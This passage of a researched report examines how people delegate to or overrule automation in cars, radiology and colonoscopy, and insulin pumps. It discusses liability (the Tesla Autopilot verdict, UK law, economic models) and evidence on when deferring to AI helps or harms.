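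The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. That is more than 80% of the total award against Tesla, and the division of fault did not reduce it.

The result depended on who was hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. Most American states bar claimants who are mainly at fault from recovering damages, so if McGee had been the one injured, his 67% share of the fault would usually have left him with nothing. A manufacturer can therefore owe huge damages when a careless delegator kills a bystander but none when the delegator is the only person killed.

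In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

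The punitive damages are probably the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of recklessness comparable to manslaughter. In 2025, a state appeals court rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, on evidence that Tesla describes as materially identical. Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla calculates the cap from its own $43 million share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million. If the cap were calculated from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

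The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes the weaker argument that there is no basis for punishing Tesla because the driver was primarily responsible. Punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company that contributed a third of the cause can still have behaved very badly.

### What remains unsettled about partial override

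So far, the case establishes that pressing the accelerator doesn't automatically make the driver the only cause of a crash. It is a trial verdict under Florida law, so other courts don't have to follow it. The percentages don't show whether the jurors thought emergency braking should have worked despite the override. They could have based the 33% entirely on the choice of road and the weak monitoring, both of which mattered before McGee touched the pedal.

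That distinction will matter if Tesla wins on appeal. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that drivers who are steering and accelerating would not expect the car to take control back. This is a reasonable argument against the braking claim, because a car that brakes while its driver is accelerating out of trouble could put her in danger. It is much weaker against the claim that Autopilot should never have been available on that road.

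The case also did not involve a complete takeover, in which the driver brakes or steers, the system switches off and the car crashes a few seconds later. More verdicts would help answer such questions but may be slow to arrive. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before this trial but has since settled at least four other Autopilot cases, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*.

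### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road, ready to intervene. The government authorises such a car together with a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine this company or suspend the authorisation, and withholding safety information from them can be a crime.

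When an authorised feature is driving the car, a person in the driving seat who could take control is the "user-in-charge". She is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, including speeding or running a red light. She must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

The car returns responsibility to her with a transition demand, a signal to take control within a set period. Her immunity lasts until she takes over or the period ends, and she then becomes legally responsible as the driver, even if she has done nothing. The car must still be able to deal safely with her failure to respond, for instance by stopping. International rules for automated lane-keeping make the car wait at least 10 seconds, in most circumstances, before it begins such an emergency stop. But in the simulator experiment described earlier, some drivers needed more than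 25 seconds to take over, even without any urgency.

Compensation is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the people injured and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a design defect. In Florida, Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict on whether the car's design was defective.

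None of this would have protected McGee. Autopilot required him to watch the road, so British law would have treated him as an ordinary driver. It would treat drivers who use Tesla's current supervised system the same way, so the clear division of responsibility does not cover the kind of automation in which driver and car share control most closely. The Act does restrict marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it doesn't, and one of the main complaints about the name "Autopilot" was that it could give this impression.

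Partial override could also make liability unclear in an authorised car. The immunity covers a person who is not controlling the vehicle, but someone pressing the accelerator controls at least part of its motion. She would probably lose the immunity, but a court might have to decide whether she had lost it for the steering as well as the speed. Manufacturers could avoid the problem by making any firm press of a pedal end self-driving completely, but then an accidental press could cause a sudden handover.

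The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Nobody can be a user-in-charge until the relevant provisions are in force and the government has authorised a car.

### Making each side pay for the whole accident

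Courts and legislators mostly ask who deserves the blame for an accident, while economists ask which liability rule would lead people and companies to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School took the economic approach in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

Shavell assumes that every vehicle is automated, so passengers can't prevent a crash by driving well. People can still affect the risk through how much they travel and how well they maintain their vehicles. He proposes an unusual form of strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was careless. Each side would pay for the other's losses, but the money would go to the state.

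Suppose two automated cars collide, causing $30,000 of harm to owner A and $10,000 to owner B. The cost that each of them finally bears depends on the rule:

| Rule | A bears | B bears |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if neither was careless | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Ordinary strict liability, with each paying the other | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Shavell's rule, with each paying the state | $40,000 | $40,000 |

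Suppose that A could have prevented the collision by spending $35,000. That would have been worthwhile, since the total harm was $40,000, but A would do it only under Shavell's rule. Under the other two, B bears part of the harm, which A has no financial reason to count. The same reasoning applies to mileage. Even a perfectly maintained car adds some risk on every trip, and its owner will take the right number of trips only if she bears the full cost of that risk.

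The drawback of these incentives is that liability no longer compensates the injured, who would have to buy their own insurance. Insurance weakens the incentives again unless premiums closely follow risk. Owners would also have a reason to hide minor collisions, since reporting one would cost both owners money and compensate neither.

Shavell assumes that all vehicles are automated, which leaves out people who refuse to delegate. If lawmakers extended his rule to them, a person driving by hand would bear the whole cost of each of her crashes, including those the other party caused. She would have good financial reasons to drive carefully, to drive less, or to delegate if the machine was safer, but she would remain free to refuse. However, the rule would cost her much more than the present one, and lawmakers would have to justify charging a careful driver for the harm when a speeding car hits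 her.

### When human drivers take less care

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2020), by Xuan Di, Xu Chen and Eric Talley of Columbia University, presents a three-level game between a lawmaker, a manufacturer of automated cars and human drivers. The lawmaker chooses the liability rule, anticipating how the others will respond. The manufacturer then decides how safe to make its cars, weighing production costs against liability. Each human driver chooses how much care to take, doing what is best for herself given what the others do.

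In the simulations, human drivers could respond to a safer road by taking less care. Economists call this moral hazard: people take more risks when something else protects them from the consequences. A simple example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that staying attentive costs a driver effort worth $100 a year. Carelessness would cost her an extra $150 a year in crashes if all the other cars had human drivers, but only $30 if they were all automated and gave way to her. When a share *p* of the other cars is automated, carelessness costs her

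150(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 150 − 120*p*

This falls below $100 once *p* passes about 42%, and above that point she is better off being careless. Her calculation leaves out most of the harm to other people because she doesn't pay for it. If a stricter liability rule doubled her share of the cost, the threshold would rise to about 83%. The liability rule therefore affects how much of the machines' safety benefit is lost to careless driving.

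These results depend on assumptions about what drivers want and how well they understand the risks, and the model contains no crash data. Real drivers rarely calculate this way, and many stay attentive out of habit or fear of injury. The Penn State simulator study suggests that moral hazard may be concentrated among people who already drive aggressively, whom liability is also least likely to deter.

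### Could refusing to delegate be negligent?

Negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person in the same situation. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposes first relaxing the law for makers of machines that are safer than people, by holding them liable only if the machine drove worse than a reasonable person would have. He would later judge people against the machine, once machines are safer than people. A driver who did her best could then be liable for a crash that a computer would have avoided.

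This standard applies to how a person drives, but it also discourages people from driving themselves. If nobody can react as quickly as the machine, the only reliable way to meet the standard is to delegate. Courts could go further and treat refusing to delegate as careless in itself.

There is precedent for blaming people who do without a safety device. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can lag in adopting new devices. Hand later proposed a test for negligence, under which a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

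Waymo's crash record gives a rough idea of whether refusing to delegate would pass this test. The company's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.67 for its taxis. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, the difference is 0.031 crashes a year. If an injury crash costs $100,000, delegating would prevent about $3,100 of harm a year. An average driver who refused automation that cost an extra $2,000 a year would therefore fail the test.

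But if a sober, attentive driver has only 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, delegating would prevent only about $800 of harm a year, and at the same price her refusal would be reasonable. Nobody has measured the real rate for drivers like her, so a court could not reliably tell whether she was reasonable to refuse.

Cost and access are also problems. Nobody can buy a Waymo taxi for a commute in the countryside. New safety technology usually appears first in expensive cars, so a strict standard would fall hardest on people who can't afford to meet it. Abbott's argument avoids part of this objection because it is about a later time, when the machines are widely available and practical to use. But it leaves open how expensive a "practical" machine can be, and whether the owner of a five-year-old automated car would be negligent for not having the latest one.

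The most serious objection to a rule that made refusal suspect is that refusing is sometimes safer. On Card Sound Road, McGee's lawful and careful choice would have been to refuse Autopilot, as the owner's manual instructed. The rule would push drivers to delegate in conditions where they should hesitate. Any comparison would have to be with a machine designed for the road and weather conditions at the time of the crash.

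When a driver takes over and crashes, a court would need to know what the car would have done if she had left it alone, and that evidence may be missing. Engineers can sometimes replay recorded sensor data through the software, but the other drivers in the replay may not react as they would have in reality. The manufacturer also usually controls both the data and the software, and it has an interest in blaming the driver. It is also unclear whether jurors would blame her, and much of the evidence comes from mock-jury studies of doctors who overrule AI.

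Courts and insurers have milder options. Under the 1976 case *Froom v Butcher*, English courts reduce the damages of an injured person who wasn't wearing a seat belt. The reduction is 25% if the belt would have prevented the injury altogether and 15% if it would have made it considerably less severe. Courts could do the same to a driver who refused to delegate, if the machine would have prevented her injuries. For harm to others, insurers could charge higher premiums for manual driving to cover the extra risk, without labelling the driver careless. They can also set premiums by individual record, so a careful driver could continue to drive by hand at a price close to the risk she adds.

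## Doctors who overrule or decline AI

In most hospitals, AI only advises and the doctor makes the decision. A doctor who overrules it therefore usually just writes a different diagnosis, whereas a driver who takes over from a car has to start driving. The best evidence on how doctors respond to this advice comes from radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, because hospitals have adopted AI more in radiology than in other fields.

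### Why doctor and AI together can do worse

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 227 radiologists, first reported in 2023. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions. Along with the X-ray, they saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probability estimates, both, or neither. Most read different patients with and without AI, but 68 read the same patients both ways. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

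The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy on the two main conditions didn't improve on average. Access to clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their error by 4%.

The gains and losses from AI advice cancel out on average. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Across all their cases, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI.

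Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own will count it as further evidence of disease. Giving it full weight would raise her estimate to 85%, and giving it a quarter of the weight would raise it to about 68%. But if both predictions were based on the same shadow, and the AI treated it as weaker evidence than she did, she should probably lower her estimate.

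If the radiologist only underweighted the AI's advice, she would still move in the right direction, though not far enough, so the advice would not be harmful. Ignoring the overlap can move her in the wrong direction.

This is why it can be better to give each case to either a doctor or AI than to combine them. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. For one common finding, the researchers calculated the best way to divide the cases if a missed diagnosis is very harmful. Radiologists would read about half of them, mostly without AI, and the AI would decide the rest alone. Compared with having radiologists read every case, this would reduce harmful errors and save about half the cost of their time.

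The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, and a more accurate system would probably take a larger share of the cases. The calculation also treats one condition at a time, whereas a real X-ray may show several. But the problem also appeared with GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

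### Which doctors gain

Yu, Moehring and colleagues analysed 140 of the same radiologists across 15 conditions in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024). They measured error as the gap, in percentage points, between the probability a radiologist gave and the one the specialists gave. With AI, one radiologist's average error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3. These are large changes, since average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect of AI ranged from a 5.6-point fall in error to an 8.9-point rise.

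Some of this spread is due to chance, but after a statistical correction, the half of the radiologists who benefited more still improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by an average of 0.36.

Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI, and neither did skill. The apparent advantage for weaker radiologists was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues used separate cases to measure skill and improvement. Using the same cases for both can be misleading, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on her unaided cases will look weak and will also seem to improve with AI when her luck returns to normal.

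The accuracy of the advice mattered much more. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' view, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by about 17 points, although this figure comes from only 371 assessments. Radiologists evidently had trouble telling good advice from bad.

The newest analysis suggests that radiologists gain more from AI when they know how reliable their own judgment is. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, compared the average confidence of each of the 227 radiologists with how often they were right. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time has no gap, and is well calibrated by this measure. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from AI than equally accurate colleagues with larger gaps, and less accurate radiologists gained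 more than equally well-calibrated colleagues who were more accurate.

A one-standard-deviation difference in calibration was associated with a difference of 0.49 percentage points in improvement. That is small in absolute terms, but the average improvement across all 15 conditions was only 0.52 points. Caplin and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which members of the public judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

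The association with calibration is somewhat fragile. It was not statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or when he looked only at 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample. A hospital shouldn't yet use a calibration score to choose who may overrule AI, though it makes sense that people who know when they are likely to be wrong are better at deciding when to take advice. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with and without the actual system, on cases like those she will see.

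### Overrides in everyday practice

Radiologists in these experiments had little chance to learn from experience with the AI, but Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large American hospital system as it introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% in the second.

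Radiologists still differed after years of use, with some rejecting half of the AI's flags and others almost none. Those who looked at a moderate share of the alerts, measured by how often they moved the cursor over them, agreed with 91% of the flags. Those who looked at few alerts and those who looked at many each agreed with 81%. The same override rate can come from ignoring the AI or from checking it closely, and anyone making a safety case that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know which.

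The fall in rejections could mean radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking. A low override rate is good only if most flags are correct. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled research in which AI of this kind detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If 100 of 1,000 scans showed a clot, such a system would correctly flag 88 of them and wrongly flag 126 of the other 900. Radiologists who accepted 84% of those 214 flags would diagnose at least 90 clots that weren't there. The hospital's system may be much more accurate, in which case accepting 84% could be about right.

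Follow-up scans can't settle the question, because fewer than 4% of patients had one within 30 days and treatment may have dissolved a clot by then. Death rates stayed about the same after the AI came into use, which is reassuring, but many other things affect whether these patients survive.

In Germany, radiologists could also choose not to use AI for a given scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 radiologists who read breast scans from about 462,000 women. The worklist showed which scans the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read those with the AI software and the rest with their usual software, partly because the usual software had better tools for examining suspicious scans.

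As a result, the scans read without AI included more of the difficult ones and more cancers. Before adjustment, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. Adjusting for the AI's tags and for which radiologists read each scan raised the difference to 17.6%. The selection effect made AI's benefit look smaller here, whereas it probably exaggerated the benefit in Tesla's figures. The adjusted figure still depends on a statistical model, because nobody assigned the scans at random.

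The German software also had a "safety net". A radiologist first read the scan without further help, and if she called it unsuspicious when the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. If one in twenty of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, radiologists missed about 58 cancers, but many of the rejections may have been correct and spared women unnecessary tests. Eisemann and colleagues planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

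### Letting AI decide how many doctors read a scan

European breast screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every scan. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists could disregard the marks. Radiologists still decided which women to recall for more tests, but they did not choose which scans to read with AI.

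The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. They reported the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
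| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, only about one scan in nine went to a second radiologist.

Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the best available check on what screening misses. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. Their 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the system passed, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

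Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have needed treatment. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers a benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This inference is reasonable, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

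For a safety case, MASAI has a major advantage over the German study because its comparison of randomly assigned groups already includes the effects of how radiologists used the AI's advice, whether well or badly. A hospital with similar radiologists and the same software can use MASAI's figures without first estimating how often its doctors will overrule the AI.

The design makes most women depend on one radiologist, who knows that the AI did not give the scan its highest score. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screeners read 60 scans with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the screeners detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such misses happen in practice, but it shows that a missing alert can also mislead a doctor.

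Software updates change which scans get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of the AI on past scans from Norway. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers seen by only one radiologist would fall from about 13% to under 7%. This update looks like an improvement, but another might not be, and MASAI's results apply directly only to the version it tested.

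### Keeping doctors able to work without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the video as she works. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which using AI raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors worked without this kind of AI after they had started using it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

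One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to draw their attention to growths. But the study was not a randomised trial, and it covered only six months. Patients examined without AI after it became available may have differed from earlier patients, or detection may have been falling anyway. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, and calls this one an early signal. The study doesn't show whether any loss of skill lasts or whether a little practice would reverse it.

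If the drop is real and AI adds 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, as in the two trials, introducing AI would still raise the overall detection rate as long as doctors used it in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. Below that level, the loss in unaided procedures would outweigh the gain in aided ones.

However, the loss falls on patients whose doctor works without AI, perhaps because the equipment has failed or the patient has declined it. A safety case that uses doctors' performance from before AI was introduced would overstate how well this fallback works. In the Polish data, doctors working without AI found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before its introduction.

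Hospitals could measure this directly by having doctors do some procedures without AI and tracking the results. Sánchez proposes regularly checking unaided competence and monitoring override rates, but acknowledges that nobody has shown that either improves safety. Patients in unaided sessions would also miss the benefit of AI. Practising on recorded videos might avoid this problem, though a recording tests only whether a doctor notices a growth, not how thoroughly she searches the bowel.

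### How mock jurors judge an override

A doctor who overrules AI and turns out to be wrong leaves a record that a machine had found what she missed. In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist in a made-up lawsuit. Some read about a missed brain bleed and others about a missed lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI, then asked, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The table gives the share who answered no, siding with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

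| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overruled a correct AI, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher than with no AI in the brain-bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share was about the same as with no AI.

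Stating the error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", and that they are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes (*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*).

The 50% figure is a weak excuse for dismissing an alert. If half of an AI's alerts are false, each alert still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. The 1% figure is more relevant to the defence, because it means the radiologist's conclusion matched a test that is nearly always right when it clears a scan. A lawyer could present either figure misleadingly, so a court would also need to hear how common the condition is.

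In 2026, the same research group tested a different workflow in a study published in Nature Health. All 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that made an existing bleed much worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

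According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of duty after one reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The second figure is close to the result with no AI, so the second reading removed most or all of the penalty for overruling the AI.

Reading every scan twice would use up much of the time that AI is supposed to save. The German safety net does almost the same thing in less time, because radiologists read each scan once and look again only when the AI's result differs from theirs. They saw such alerts on fewer than 1% of the scans in the AI group. Radiologists also form their own opinion before they see an alert.

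### The pressure to defer

These judgments give doctors a reason to follow AI even when they think it is wrong. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being right. If the radiologist orders another test, she loses almost nothing, but the patient has to worry and may be exposed to radiation. If she dismisses the alert and a bleed is later found, nearly three-quarters of mock jurors would side against her. She may therefore order the test even when it is not in the patient's interest. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, told Penn State in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that a mistaken disagreement with AI "will be used against you" and that patients and the health system pay for the extra tests.

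Deferring is also legally safer when the AI finds nothing. The mock jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI also missed than on one who worked without AI. They were more lenient if they knew that the AI's "clear" results were rarely wrong. A doctor who correctly overrules AI doesn't benefit legally, since the patient has no reason to sue.

Doctors find it hard to resist bad advice even without this pressure. Sánchez describes an experiment where 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than in real use, and nobody's health was at stake. Still, if even very experienced doctors follow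 wrong advice this often, a safety case can't assume they will catch most of the AI's errors. A legal penalty for disagreeing would make that assumption less realistic.

Nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits makes doctors defer to AI. Sánchez calls the idea that AI will increase defensive testing an untested hypothesis. The radiologists who rejected fewer clot alerts over time may have been worried about liability, but they may equally have come to trust the system. The law can also discourage deference, since a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis. Sánchez thinks refusing to use AI at all is not yet negligent, because using it is not yet customary.

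Mock jurors may judge differently from real ones because they read only a short description, whereas a real jury hears witnesses from both sides, sees the scan and discusses the case before deciding. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes the lack of detail as a limitation. Expert witnesses could make the AI's finding seem less important, for example by testifying that many good radiologists would have missed the same bleed, or more important, by pointing to the bleed on the screen. Participants answered only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, but a real plaintiff must also prove that the mistake caused the injury.

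Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. American mock-jury results are a poor guide to these claims because judges in England decide medical negligence cases without a jury. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. These records would help a court assess an override by the doctor's reasons and help a hospital learn whether its doctors are overruling the AI in the right cases.

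In the United States, the experiments could influence what hospitals pay even if they predict verdicts badly. Most malpractice cases settle, and lawyers on both sides negotiate based on what they expect a jury would do. If the experiments convince them that jurors punish doctors for overruling AI, a mistaken override will cost more to settle.

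## Insulin pump users who leave automated mode

A person with type 1 diabetes who switches off her insulin pump's automation risks almost entirely her own health, unlike a radiologist who overrules AI, who risks a patient's. Coupling, the effect of one user's choice on other people's risk, is therefore close to zero, apart from unusual cases such as a driver who passes out from low blood sugar. This makes total risk the average of the delegators' and refusers' rates of harm, weighted by group size. Those rates are hard to measure because people leave automated mode for reasons that also affect their blood sugar.

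### How the pump sets the dose

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and coma. Too little insulin for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and they call the share of time a patient spends in that range "time in range".

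In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose, an algorithm predicts its future level, and the pump raises, lowers or suspends the background flow of insulin. If glucose is at 150 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it would reach 90 in half an hour, so the algorithm cuts the insulin now, even though 150 is above its target. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G pump adjusts the flow every five minutes and adds correction doses when glucose is high, according to *Sex Differences in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics and Glucose Variability*.

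Users still have to tell most systems about meals, because food raises glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it. This is why doctors call these systems "hybrid" closed loops. *Achieving Glycemic Targets in and out‐of‐School* covers 1,341 Italian children with the 780G, who got about 37% of their insulin from manual doses. Even a user who never leaves automated mode therefore makes many dosing decisions herself. Researchers are testing systems that need no meal entries. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a crossover trial in which 24 adolescents tried one.

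### Why people left the first system

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. Users had to calibrate its sensor with a finger-prick blood test two to four times a day. The pump could also exit its automated setting, Auto Mode, without the user choosing to.

Many insulin pump users stopped using Auto Mode. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 patients, nearly all of whom started Auto Mode successfully. At least 28% had stopped using it after three months, and 33% after a year. In *Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020), 28 of 92 young people stopped within six months. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that 16 of 83 patients at a Boston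 children's hospital did the same, and that those who continued spent between 10% and 90% of their time in Auto Mode.

Counting only the users who stopped using automated mode understates how much people dosed by hand. *Increased proportion of time in hybrid closed-loop "Auto Mode"* (Duffus, Al Ta'ani and colleagues, 2020) studied 96 young patients with the 670G pump. The median patient spent 38.5% of the time in Auto Mode, or about nine hours a day, and about a quarter of patients didn't use it at all.

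These users were mostly refusing the chores that came with delegation, which engineers can remove. Distrust of the algorithm explains little of why they stopped. Of the 26 people in the study by Lal and colleagues who had stopped after a year, 16 blamed the sensor, and only five cited fear of low glucose or a preference for injections. The young people who stopped complained most about calibrations, alarms and the time the system took up, and the Boston patients complained about calibrations and forced exits.

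The young people who stopped also tended to have the worst glucose control. Doctors measure average glucose over two or three months with a blood test called HbA1c, and a higher percentage is worse. Each extra percentage point at the start multiplied the odds of stopping by 2.7. If a patient at 8% had a 20% chance of stopping, a patient at 9% would have a 40% chance.

Patients with poor control probably also have the most to gain. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* reports that time in range on a newer pump rose by 27 percentage points among people who began with an HbA1c above about 9%, and by 4 points among those below about 6.6%. Suppose the two groups were equally large, and 60% of the first and 90% of the second stayed in automated mode. The average gain would be 9.9 points, but a manufacturer who multiplied average use by average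 benefit would estimate 11.6. The estimate is too high because use and benefit have a negative covariance, as with pilots and collision-avoidance commands. Some of the 27 points, though, may reflect recovery from an unusually bad period that would have happened without the pump.

### How long people stay with newer systems

The median Omnipod 5 user in that study spent 99% of the time in automated mode. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed roughly 100 people with the same pump for a year, and nine stopped. Three stopped out of preference, two because of safety concerns about their own mistakes, and the others for reasons such as pregnancy or skin reactions. A review of research on these systems, *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*, also reports much better retention with the 780G than with the 670G.

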